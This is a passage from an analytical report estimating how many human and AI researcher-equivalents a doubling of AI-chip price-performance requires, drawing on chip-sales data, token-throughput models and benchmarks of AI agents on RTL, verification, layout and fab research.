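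This is a fair complaint about the word "harder", and Bloom and colleagues concede much of it. They write that a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" If you count transistors added per chip instead of doublings, a unit of research effort in their data achieved more than 150,000 times as much in 2014 as in 1971.

The choice of yardstick doesn't affect R, because only the ratio of new to old price-performance matters for AI labour, whatever the starting point. DeLong's point does mean we can't assume that the next doubling will need as much labour as a past one did. A doubling takes more people as the industry advances, so R has to be based on the current workforce.

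### What has happened since 2014

The data end in 2014, before most of the spending on AI chips. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure in the final version, published in 2020. Shulman had done a similar early analysis, mainly with data from Intel and other large chipmakers. He told Patel that the industry had got four to five doublings of computing per doubling of labour. He thought the figure had fallen a little as Moore's law slowed, but less than one might expect, because research effort was also growing more slowly.

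The manufacturing side suggests a bigger drop. Nintil questioned grouping a foundry with a firm such as Broadcom, and noted that Intel dominated the totals. Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while AMD's rose 2.4-fold, yet AMD's processors improved much more than Intel's in the following years. The blog therefore counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, the firms whose job is to fit more transistors onto a chip. Their spending rose 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about 8-fold after correcting for wages. Correcting for consumer prices instead gives nearly the same answer.

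Nintil concluded that the result stands and matches the narrow estimate. The comparison is a little misleading because the narrow count took 43 years to rise 8-fold, while this count took 20. This count therefore grew about 10.5% a year, which implies an r of 3.3.

TSMC's research spending continued to grow at that pace, rising 3.6-fold from $2.2 billion in 2016 to $7.9 billion in 2025. If wages grew at 3.3% a year, effective research rose 2.7-fold, or about 11% a year. Dividing the 35% growth in transistor counts by this rate gives an r of 3.2. Using the recent growth of AI chip price-performance instead, which is 40% a year continuously compounded, gives 3.7. Both values of r are probably too low for the industry, since TSMC took on more of the leading-edge work as rivals such as GlobalFoundries dropped out. Nintil also questions whether American wages are the right correction for firms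 in Taiwan and Europe, though this affects r less.

NVIDIA's spending has grown much faster. Its research budget more than doubled in two years, from about $8.7 billion in fiscal 2024 to $18.6 billion in fiscal 2026. In the quarter that ended in April 2026, it was $6.3 billion, 58% more than a year earlier, according to NVIDIA's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026). Taken at face value, this means research effort has doubled about as fast as price-performance, which gives an r of roughly 1. That is too pessimistic, because the budget also pays for software, networking, higher salaries, computing and chips that haven't reached the market yet. But it is a reason not to apply an r of 5 to AI chips with much confidence. That figure is a long-run average for transistor counts, and the recent evidence fits an r between 3 and 5 better. At an r of 3, each doubling would need about 26% more labour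 than the last.

These rates affect R in two ways. First, multiplying today's H by B assumes that the workforce stays the same size during the doubling. If it has to grow by 15% from one doubling to the next, R is about 7% higher than this product, which is too little to matter. Second, and more importantly, the values below describe the industry in 2025 and early 2026, and each doubling that human researchers complete before AI systems take over adds another 15 to 26% to R.

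### Low, central and high values

| | H | R (at B = 1.7 years) | How it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40,000 | 70,000 | Half of NVIDIA's research staff, and 18% of everyone else's, following the share of AI chips in TSMC's sales |
| Central | 100,000 | 170,000 | Between the headcount of 75,000 and the 133,000 people whom the credited budgets could pay at $250,000 each |
| High | 250,000 | 425,000 | The credited budgets divided by average graduate pay, or all 185,000 researchers at these firms plus a third more for everyone outside them |

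The central value allows for the groups that the headcount omits and for the equipment included in the spending figure. Dividing the firms' entire $82 billion by graduate pay gives a still higher number, more than 600,000 effective researchers, but that counts spending on phone chips, business software and test wafers as labour on AI chips. A doubling that came entirely from chip design might take fewer than 40,000 people, if enough design gains remained to be found.

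The high value of R is six times the low one. With the 10 million AI worker-equivalents of the earlier example, the thinking would take between two and a half and sixteen days, with a central estimate of six. The invented figure of 340,000 researcher-years behind the 12-day result is twice the central estimate but within the range. Varying B from 1.4 to 2.3 years moves the central R only between 140,000 and 230,000.

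## Counting the AI workers available for hardware research

N describes a workforce that does not exist yet, so nobody can look it up in an annual report. The chips that would run it do exist, and a language model does its work by writing text, so one can go from chips to text and from text to hours of work:

N = C × (3600 × v / k) × (168 / 40)

C is the computing power assigned to hardware research, in units of one NVIDIA H100. v is the number of tokens a model generates per second on each unit, averaged over day and night, and k is the number of tokens it needs to do an hour of a skilled person's work. The last factor adjusts for a program running 168 hours a week while a person works 40.

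The formula assumes that AI systems can do the research, but current ones can't do everything an employee does. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two strongest on its index, on its own work tasks, and none met its standard for employees (*Our latest work*).

### The stock of chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. A million of Google's TPU v7 chips count as 2.3 million H100e. Customers had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 20 million physical AI chips had also shipped by then, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

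Data centres need time to install the chips they buy. The number running at the end of 2025 was 16 million H100e if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. About 12 million H100e had been sold by the second quarter of 2025, so the total a year later was about 31 million. If installation takes a quarter, roughly 30 million H100e were running in autumn 2026. This is the least uncertain number in the calculation, because most of Epoch AI's sales estimates have a 90% confidence interval of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

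### How much text a chip writes

A model first reads its input and then writes its answer one token at a time. Arithmetic speed limits reading, and memory speed usually limits writing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzes both steps for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on NVIDIA racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs. Fetching the weights for each new token takes a rack about 0.9 milliseconds whether it is serving one user or hundreds, so operators serve many users together so that each fetch produces more tokens. With 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request, adding users stops increasing a rack's output at about 870 users, where arithmetic becomes the limit.

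Epoch AI adjusted these theoretical speeds to match 111 benchmark runs, which cut the estimate for one kind of rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. It then applied the model to the 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs sold in the largest racks' configuration by the end of 2025. Those GPUs provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power, equivalent to 8 million H100s.

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output of all 3.4 million GPUs, tokens per second | Output per H100e, tokens per second |
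|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2,500 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 750 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 60 |

The length of the input therefore changes the answer 40-fold. AI agents have long inputs because they work through a task in many steps and reread their earlier steps each time. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed recorded coding sessions and found a median request of 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 of output. The chip has already processed most of that input and can fetch the results from memory, so the table's worst row is too pessimistic. If 95% of the input is fetched this way, the median request has about 4,400 new tokens of input, or 11 for each token of output, which is between the table's first two rows. Fetching the stored results still takes time, so the middle row, 750 tokens a second, is a reasonable choice.

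That figure needs three corrections before it applies to a frontier model on an average chip. Kimi K2.6 is about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025, and stronger models are bigger. GPT-5.5 sells for 7.5 times as much per token as Kimi K2.6. If half of that price is profit, as Epoch AI guesses, GPT-5.5 costs about four times as much to run, which reduces the figure from 750 to 190. Quilici and colleagues' comparison also suggests that frontier models are bigger. It puts Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models in the same size range as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

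Most other chips also serve agents less well than Blackwell chips. In mid-2026, Blackwell chips had half of the world's peak computing power but 73% of its modelled capacity for agents. The average H100e therefore does about two thirds as much work as a Blackwell H100e, which reduces the figure of 190 to 130.

Chips also stand idle part of the time. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that chips serving models are busy 40 to 70% of the time. At 50%, the average falls to 65 tokens a second. (Research agents could fill the quiet hours better than customers do, so this may be too strict.)

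Estimating this figure from prices gives a much lower one. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, including the charges for input, or $60 per million. If half of that is profit, the tokens cost $30 per million to produce. Dwarkesh Patel says in the interview *Dylan Patel* that renting a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $10 to $13 billion a year. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100e. An H100e therefore costs about $12,500 a year, or $1.40 an hour. At $30 per million tokens, it would have to produce 47,000 tokens an hour, or 13 a second, to cover its rent.

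The two routes give 13 and 65 tokens a second, a fivefold difference. Anthropic's margin may be well above half, which would raise the lower figure. The higher figure may be too high for commercial services, because it rests on a model tuned to benchmarks and these services have to answer each user quickly. The central estimate of v is 30 tokens a second, roughly the geometric mean of the two figures, which serve as the low and high estimates.

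### How much text an hour of work takes

The least certain number in the calculation is how many tokens a model needs to do an hour of human work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates it in two ways. The first starts from human thinking speed, about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 30,000 an hour. This assumes that a model's token is worth as much as a person's. The second counts the tokens models use on tasks that take people a known amount of time. On software tasks from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, GPT-5 typically wrote between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, or 3 to 30 times the first estimate.

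01.me's blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) uses 57.6 million output tokens for a 160-hour working month, or 360,000 an hour. By Epoch AI's conversion, Meta's employees each use about a million output tokens a day, and some of Apple's engineers may use about five million. Over an eight-hour day, that is 125,000 to 625,000 an hour, though these people also do work themselves. A central k of 300,000 tokens an hour, with limits of 100,000 and a million, fits all of these figures.

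The evidence comes from software tasks that models can already finish. Harder research may take many failed attempts per success. In the interview with Patel, Shulman expected early systems to compensate for their weaknesses this way, with thousands of copies of a weaker model doing the work of one person. They could, for instance, generate many answers and take a majority vote. However, better models often need less text for the same task.

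Counting the agents a chip can run, instead of using k, would greatly overstate the number of AI workers. In one of Quilici and colleagues' tests, eight of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs ran 384 coding sessions at once, or 48 per GPU. But the sessions kept their original timing, in which an agent spends much of its time waiting for a program to run or a person to reply.

With the central values, one H100e generates 108,000 tokens an hour, enough for 0.36 hours of skilled work. It can run 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour work week, so each H100e provides 1.5 worker-equivalents. The estimate falls to 0.2 at 13 tokens a second and a million tokens per hour of work, and rises to 10 at 65 tokens a second and 100,000 tokens per hour of work. The factor of 4.2 applies only when the calculation starts from an hourly rate, because tokens per week already cover all 168 hours.

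### Earlier counts

Epoch AI's own estimate, from autumn 2025, was much higher. It calculated that OpenAI's chips for serving models, about 480,000 H100e, produced 19 trillion tokens of GPT-5 output a day. This gave 7 million workers, or about 15 per H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to 300 million. That output implies 460 tokens a second per H100e, close to the 375 that the 2026 hardware model gives for a model of that class at half load. Both estimates assume nearly the same amount of text per hour of work, so the difference from the 1.5 above comes mostly from v, because frontier models have grown and the prices suggest slower delivery.

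01.me's count for early 2026 is lower, at 6.8 million AI workers worldwide. One of its methods divides the AI industry's annual revenue of about $90 billion by the cost of a worker's tokens. This measures the labour customers already pay for, so it gives a lower bound on what the chips could do.

Older estimates started from the brain's computing speed. Davidson (2023) noted in the *Takeoff speeds report* that an NVIDIA A100 chip rented for $1 an hour and delivered about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A common median guess for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so ten such chips could run a brain's worth of computation for $10 an hour. An H100 is about three times as fast and rents for $1.40 an hour, so the same calculation now gives $4 to $5.

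Davidson added that heavy demand for AI could push chip prices back up, and that the supply of chips would then limit how many AI workers could run. This has begun to happen, with the price of a GPU-hour rising about 30% in early 2026. The weaker part of the calculation is the assumption that a language model uses as much arithmetic per hour of work as a brain does, which it need not. When Epoch AI applied both methods to OpenAI's hardware, the brain figure gave 100,000 workers and the token method gave 7 million. The updated $4 to $5 is close to the $4 an hour implied by the central token estimate only by coincidence.

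Shulman's estimate from the same year was much larger. He told Patel that existing fabs made tens of millions of advanced GPUs a year, and that with software as efficient as a human, each GPU could do the work of at least 40 people. The research workforce would grow from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. A factor of four in the 40 comes from GPUs working all 168 hours of the week. The remaining factor of ten comes from quality, as Shulman assumed that each AI copy would match the very best people in its field, with more education and focus than any of them.

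Shulman's chip count has held up reasonably well. It was too high if he meant AI chips alone, since only about 20 million had shipped in total by late 2025, but today's 30 million H100e make up for that. His hours factor also holds up, but his assumptions about workers per chip and quality don't. By the central estimate, an H100e runs about a third of a frontier-model worker at any moment, not the whole one Shulman assumed, and no measurement supports his tenfold bonus for quality. At 1.5 worker-equivalents per H100e, all 30 million would supply 45 million worker-equivalents, but that would leave no chips for anything else.

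### What else the chips are for

The companies whose models would do the research probably have less than half of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of the five leading developers at the end of 2025 as 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The total of 6.1 million was between 38% and 51% of the AI computing power in operation. The rest serves smaller AI companies, cloud customers, image and biology models, and the systems that choose what people see on social media. About half of Meta's chips ran such social media systems in mid-2025.

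The leading AI companies' share of the world's computing power is growing. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and at that pace it would have reached about 5 million H100e by autumn 2026. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's computing power and kept growing a third faster than everyone else, they would have about 80% within five years.

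An AI developer's hardware research would have to compete with its customers for computing power. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve models and half for research and training. Use of AI, measured in tokens, is growing about tenfold a year by Epoch AI's rough proxies, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours. It also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a 300,000-H100e data centre that xAI built and part of a second one, a price that Epoch AI thinks may include a large premium.

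When a company has more customers than it can serve, running AI researchers costs it the sales it could have made with the same chips. Half a million H100e rent for about $6 billion a year. At $60 per million output tokens, a year of their output would sell for $12 billion at the low value of v and $28 billion at the central value. A company short of chips would therefore want a large and fairly certain return before using them for chip design.

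AI developers have more reason to use their AI workers for software research than for hardware research. If AI workers make a developer's models 10% cheaper to run, a company with 5 million H100e gains the equivalent of another 500,000 as soon as it installs the update. A better chip design would help only the chips it buys later. OpenAI and Anthropic also own very little of the hardware they use, so much of the benefit of a better chip would go to its designer and to the cloud companies that buy it. Developers are already spending heavily on software research. According to Epoch AI, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has been doubling about every month.

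There is still a strong case for spending something on hardware. Buyers paid $60 billion for AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of $240 billion a year. At twice the price-performance, the same computation would cost $120 billion less a year, which is twenty times the $6 billion rent. Chip designers are best placed to collect that gain. Google designs its own chips and has a frontier model, so it could supply the AI workers itself and keep the gain. NVIDIA could rent AI workers from a developer, and $6 billion would be about a third of its research budget. Shulman's ranking of software over hardware is therefore a good guide to which research would come first, but a weak argument that hardware research would get no chips.

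Training uses another share of the computing power, because a developer that stops training new models soon has weaker AI workers than its rivals. Hardware research also needs computing power for experiments such as simulating a circuit before sending it to the fab. Engineers run these simulations mostly on ordinary processors but increasingly on GPUs. A million AI engineers would request far more simulations than today's engineers do.

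### Low, central and high values

In the low case below, 100,000 H100e go to hardware research, which is 2% of the computing power of a company of OpenAI's size. The central case is 500,000, which is 10% of such a company's computing power and less than 2% of the world's. The high case is 3 million, or 10% of all the computing power running worldwide. These shares are guesses about what companies would choose.

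| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e running AI hardware researchers (C) | 100,000 | 500,000 | 3 million |
| Output tokens per second per H100e (v) | 13 | 30 | 65 |
| Output tokens per hour of skilled work (k) | 1 million | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Worker-equivalents per H100e | 0.2 | 1.5 | 10 |
| N | 20,000 | 750,000 | 30 million |

The high estimate of N is 1,500 times the low one, but each requires three errors in the same direction. If the errors are independent, combining their sizes on a logarithmic scale gives a more plausible range of about 90,000 to 7 million. The earlier worked example used 10 million, which is just above this range.

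The central N is 7.5 times the human workforce of 100,000, but 7.5 times the labour will not produce 7.5 times the progress. The low N is a fifth of the human workforce. Using R / N alone there would be badly misleading, because it leaves out the human workers and gives 8.5 years for a doubling that they manage in 1.7 years without AI. Whenever N isn't much larger than H, the divisor should be N + H.

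All these values use the chips of autumn 2026. At a constant share of the world's stock, C grows 2.6-fold a year, which doubles N about every nine months. Capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold over the past year, but Epoch AI expects that growth to slow because the step from the H200 to the GB300 was unusually large, raising capacity per chip eightfold. Bigger models will use up some of the gain. Even so, N grows much faster with each year of delay than R, which rises by 15 to 26% per doubling.

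### Counting by cost

Another approach starts from cost. At $1.40 per H100e-hour, an hour of AI work costs about $4 in the central estimate, with a range from 60 cents to $30. An outside customer paying $60 per million tokens would spend about $18 for the same hour, with a range from $6 to $60. A researcher who costs $250,000 a year works out to about $125 an hour. Epoch AI made the same comparison in 2025, counting only the charge for output, and found $1 to $10 an hour for GPT-5 and $50 to $100 for a software engineer.

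The AI worker is cheaper throughout these ranges, so N is limited by how much companies would spend. About $33 billion of the chip industry's research budget is credited to AI chips. Spent entirely on AI workers, it would buy 4 million worker-equivalents at the cost of the chips, or about 900,000 at list prices. The central N of 750,000 would take about a fifth of the budget at cost. AI companies already spend sums this large. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a higher yearly rate than the whole credited budget.

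A price per hour can be misleading, however, because an agent may do the first hours of a project cheaply and then get stuck. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure of this called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a human and an agent make equal progress on the same problem. The agent is better value only below that budget.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time. Two prolific contributors told METR, in effect, that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then spent more than $10,000 having agents try to beat the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to improve it, but when METR reran their final versions, the gains were indistinguishable from timing noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and the highest horizon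 was about $3,000, or 20 hours of a person's work. Stronger models have appeared since, but the gap between 20 hours and a 170,000-researcher-year project is very large.

METR explains the pattern with a comparison to apple-picking. An agent that can reach only the lower branches soon picks them clean, and a second copy can't reach any higher. Ten thousand copies of an agent with a $3,000 horizon are therefore not equivalent to ten thousand researchers, however cheap their tokens are. The worker-equivalents in the table make sense only once agents keep pace with people at any budget. METR notes that the horizon no longer exists at that point.

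In most of the NanoGPT runs, 70 to 90% of the spending went on H100 experiments rather than running the agents. METR attributes part of this to its set-up, which gave the agents constant access to four H100 machines and so little reason to economise. If hardware research divided its chips in the same way, only 50,000 to 150,000 of the 500,000 H100e would be available to run the researchers, and the central N would fall to between 75,000 and 225,000.

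## Judging how much hardware research AI can take over

N counts AI workers as if each could do any job in hardware research. In late 2026, AI systems do some of those jobs well and others badly, and a few require physical work. Because the tasks left to people can limit how quickly price-performance doubles, the estimate must account for the share of hardware research that AI can do.

### The kinds of work

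Engineers begin a chip project with the architecture, deciding how much memory, arithmetic and wiring the chip should have. They then write the design in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies what each circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock. Verification engineers check that the code meets the specification. Physical designers turn the code into a layout, the exact geometry of the transistors and wires that the fab will print. Meanwhile, other researchers improve the manufacturing process.

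| Kind of work | On a computer | In a laboratory or fab |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Simulating how fast different designs would run | Almost nothing |
| Circuit descriptions | Writing and revising RTL code | Nothing |
| Verification | Simulating the design and proving properties of it | Testing the first finished chips |
| Physical layout | Placing and wiring circuits, checking timing | Nothing, though the design rules come from fab measurements |
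| Process development | Simulating transistors, analysing wafer data | Running and measuring test wafers |
| Equipment | Designing parts, writing control software | Building and testing prototypes |
| Materials | Simulating chemistry | Making and testing samples |

Published tests of AI mostly cover the top four rows, which account for only about a third of the labour. Of the 75,500 researchers in the headcount for AI chips, 25,500 (34%) work for chip designers, 10,000 (13%) for design-software firms, and 40,000 (53%) for TSMC, the equipment makers and the memory makers. AI could therefore become very good at designing chips while people still do most of the labour.

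### Improving a processor core

*From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, provides the best evidence on architecture. In it, AI agents improved BOOM, an open-source processor core that teams of researchers had worked on for more than a decade. In each round, agents studied performance data from an existing version, proposed changes and wrote the RTL code. An evaluation system that the agents couldn't alter then simulated the result on excerpts from SPEC CPU2017, a standard set of test programs. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and no human took part in the rounds.

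In less than a month, the agents produced a core that executes 85% more instructions per clock cycle and can run at a 27% higher clock frequency, which makes it 2.34 times as fast on the full test programs. Its area grew by 33%. Some of the improvements required the agents to diagnose a problem first. One agent noticed that memory requests were queuing although the memory had spare capacity, and traced this to separate parts of the cache labelling their requests with the same number. Fixing this cut the wait for such requests by 7 to 32%, depending on the program.

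The result is weaker evidence about frontier processor design. BOOM was well behind commercial processors, and the agents took their ideas from published research, so they were partly catching up. The Berkeley team also spent many months designing the system before the final run.

The agents optimised the core for an old 130-nanometre process because its data are public. The owners of modern processes don't allow outsiders to show their data to an AI model. When the team tried the finished design on a commercial 16-nanometre process, its slowest signal path was about 14% longer than BOOM's, which reduces the speed-up from 2.34-fold to about 1.6-fold. Performance per unit of area, which matters more for FLOP per dollar, rises about 1.3-fold on the modern process, compared with nearly 1.8-fold on the old one.

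### Circuit code and whole chips

AI has progressed furthest in writing RTL. *BEHAVE* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra wrote correct code on the first attempt for 95.7 to 99.4% of the problems in three established benchmarks and 85.0% of those in a harder new one.

Code can pass its tests and still be wrong or wasteful. *LLMs in Digital EDA*, a review by Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis (2026), cites a finding that 44.2% of AI-written designs that passed simulation failed a formal check against a reference design. It also cites correct designs that took up 1.11 to 1.38 times the area of versions optimised by people. If cost is proportional to area, using 1.38 times the area would cancel almost half a doubling of price-performance. Some of the review's evidence is out of date. It mentions systems that failed completely on designs longer than about 3,500 lines, but the Berkeley agents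 worked on a complete core that can run Linux.

*ChiProgramBench* (2026) tests something closer to research. Agents must work out what an unknown circuit does by experimenting with its pins, then build an efficient equivalent. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.44 to 0.48, while four other set-ups scored 0.1 or less. Across all the models, only 12 to 15% of attempts fully reproduced the circuit's function.

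Agents can also take a small chip from a written specification to a layout. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, March 2026) describes an agent that did this in 12 hours, starting from a 219-word document. The processor it produced is simple and should run at 1.48 GHz, with a benchmark score roughly equal to that of a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011.

*ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a slower but larger example, a processor with memory and input-output circuits that contains 224,181 logic cells. The agents needed 16 sessions and fixed 12 recorded problems, including code errors and a tool that timed out. The final layout passed the standard checks that designers run before tape-out, but at a clock speed of only 25 MHz, and nobody has manufactured it.

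These demonstrations show that agents can complete every step, but commercial chips have billions of transistors, and an AI chip sells only if it outperforms its rivals. Some agent projects still rely on people for direction. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a human set the goals, suggested approaches, approved the work and decided when to stop, while agents did the detailed design and testing.

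### Verification

AI is much weaker at verification, which is one of the largest jobs in chip design. *DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tests agents on 95 tasks that took 19 experts three months to prepare. For each task, the agent gets a specification and a list of the design's inputs and outputs, but can't see the design itself. It can run simulations, and it must write a plan and a complete testbench, the program that feeds a design inputs and checks its outputs. The testbench succeeds only if it accepts the correct design, predicts its behaviour exactly, exercises enough of it and catches the bugs in deliberately faulty versions.

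GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 21% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 17%. Qian and colleagues found that many failures began with an incomplete list of the features to check, and that a testbench could exercise most of a design without catching its bugs.

Results based on pass rates can look better because a test that checks very little can still pass. In *AgentDV* (2026), Claude's tests had an average pass rate of 80.9% across nine designs when the model worked in a loop with simulation tools, although the rate fell to 55% on two cryptographic circuits with complex internal structures. The DVBench result is the better guide to how much work an engineer could hand over, because the purpose of verification is to find bugs. It may slightly understate this, since an engineer could repair a nearly correct testbench in less time than it takes to write one.

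### Layout with commercial tools

Language models are better at answering questions about physical chip design than at writing the scripts that designers use to control their software. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 353 layout problems. GPT-5.5 scored 73% on finding the causes of design problems, but wrote correct scripts on the first attempt only 46% of the time for one commercial tool and 42% for another. About 92% of the failed scripts used the right command with wrong or missing details.

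This kind of error is fairly easy to fix. The team wrote down senior engineers' working methods in files that the agents could consult, including example scripts, advice on settings and guides to common faults. Agents failed in the early stages of a full layout without the files, but with them finished three small designs on TSMC's 28-nanometre process with no timing or design-rule violations. However, the test did not check that the layouts matched their circuits.

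*OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark from an overlapping team, shows a similar jump. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 18.9% of the tasks alone and 84.4% inside a system of cooperating agents with such files. Part of the gain probably came from the agents' ability to run the tools and correct their mistakes, rather than from the written knowledge. Both teams also used far older processes than the 5-nanometre generation behind current AI chips, which has stricter rules.

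### What chip firms and software vendors report

Whenever NVIDIA moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw a library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells, the small circuits from which it builds larger ones. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said this used to take eight engineers about 10 months. A program called NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. Dally said the results are better than human designs, according to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*.

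However, the 80 person-months saved are a tiny share of the research needed for a doubling. They equal 6.7 researcher-years, about 1/25,000 of the central R of 170,000, and this comparison leaves out the work of building NVCell. The example is more useful as evidence that an AI system can take over a whole task when software can score every attempt. Dally also said that AI had found other circuits 20 to 30% better than human ones, but he called verification the "really long pole" in chip development. NVIDIA still emulates its designs on other hardware to check that they work, and Dally thinks fully automatic chip design is a long way off.

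OpenAI (2026) says that it and Broadcom took Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for an advanced chip of this kind. It credits the speed partly to its own models and partly to close work between its hardware and software teams and Broadcom's experience. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom supplied knowledge of connectivity and other areas. There is no comparable project without AI, so nobody can say how many months the models saved.

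Design-software companies publish larger numbers. Synopsys reports a speed-up of "up to 50×" in producing validated RTL in one selected workflow, and Cadence reports productivity gains in selected early design tasks. Both companies are describing tools they sell, and "up to" refers to the best case. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) warns against multiplying such figures or applying them to a whole chip project, because the vendors chose different tasks, baselines and standards for accepting the result. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 115 agent systems, describes one Synopsys workflow that writes RTL from a specification, checks its style and generates unit tests. AI is already strongest at those steps. If they make up a tenth of a project's labour, speeding them up 50-fold saves slightly less than a tenth of the total.

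### Research in the fab

Evidence on manufacturing research is much thinner. Nenni (2026), in *TSMC Expands Use of NVIDIA AI Technologies Across Chip Production Operations*, relays NVIDIA's figures for TSMC. Moving lithography calculations from ordinary processors to GPUs improved their cycle time and cost-effectiveness by 20 to 50%, and NVIDIA's software can speed up the simulation of new chip materials by as much as 50 times. TSMC also uses AI to inspect wafers for defects, and the two companies are building a virtual copy of a fab where engineers can try out changes.

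Most of these gains come from faster calculation, which helps researchers without replacing them. A 50-fold faster simulation lets a chemist screen far more materials, but somebody still has to deposit the best candidates on a wafer and measure them. TSMC's job advertisement *R&D AI & Intelligent Tool Development Engineer* suggests that much of this work depends on personal contact. The company is setting up a research team in the United States to work "shoulder-to-shoulder" with equipment suppliers on AI-driven tools, from prototype to testing on a real process.

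ASML (2026) says that in early pilots, AI identified certain machine faults more than 70% faster than before and as accurately as engineers. AI has also helped its engineers explore more than 12,000 component designs, and it reduces the manual trial and error in adjusting the light source of its EUV machines. ASML says that AI is there to "augment our engineers, not replace them", and that the engineers define the problems and test the results under real conditions. The company has reasons to reassure its staff, but its examples fit the statement. Neither ASML nor TSMC describes an agent that plans a manufacturing experiment, runs it and learns from the outcome.

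### Why chips might come later than software

People often expect AI to automate software research before chip research, partly because chip engineers learn much of their craft from colleagues, not from books. Models failed at commercial layout tools without help, which supports this reasoning. But they did much better after engineers wrote down their methods, which suggests that such knowledge isn't hard to pass on, at least for layout. TSMC's register of trade secrets also shows that a lot of process knowledge is already written down. What a technician notices about a particular machine may be harder to record.

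A stronger obstacle is that the data are private. Hardware code makes up less than 0.1% of public code, according to Youngman and colleagues, so a general model has seen little of it, and the Berkeley core shows what happens when agents can't see the data for a modern process. But the owners can use their own data. NVIDIA trained an internal language model on its design documents, including the RTL for every GPU it has designed. ASML bought about 11% of the French AI company Mistral in 2025, and Mistral's model helps write the software for ASML's machines, according to ASML's *2025 Annual Report*. Secrecy therefore holds back AI developers and universities more than it does chip firms. It would still divide an AI workforce, because no single company has NVIDIA's designs, TSMC's process data and ASML's machine data.

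The remaining reason is slow feedback. A programmer can often test a change in minutes, while each round of the Berkeley project took 41 hours, mostly for simulation and other checks. Agents that write designs faster than computers can check them would have to wait, as Wang also argues. More computers and better software can shorten this wait. Youngman and colleagues cite models that estimate a design's power use to within 2% at more than six times the usual speed. Design tools also score every attempt precisely on timing, area and broken rules, which helps AI systems learn by trial and error, as NVCell did.

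None of this helps much with test wafers. So the case for a long lag behind software looks weak for chip design but much stronger for process and equipment research, where the experiments are physical and there is little evidence that AI can run them.

### The share AI can do

The table below combines this evidence with the distribution of research labour. The split of the chip designers' 34% among the first four rows is an assumption. The other labour shares come from the headcount, with materials research included under process development. The shares of work that AI can do are judgements, not measurements.

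| Kind of work | Share of labour | AI can do now: low | Central | High | Work on a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 4% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Circuit descriptions | 6% | 30% | 60% | 85% | 100% |
| Verification | 14% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Physical layout | 10% | 10% | 30% | 80% | 100% |
| Design software | 13% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Process and materials | 26.5% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 60% |
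| Equipment | 26.5% | 5% | 15% | 30% | 65% |
| All research | 100% | 10% | 24% | 45% | 79% |

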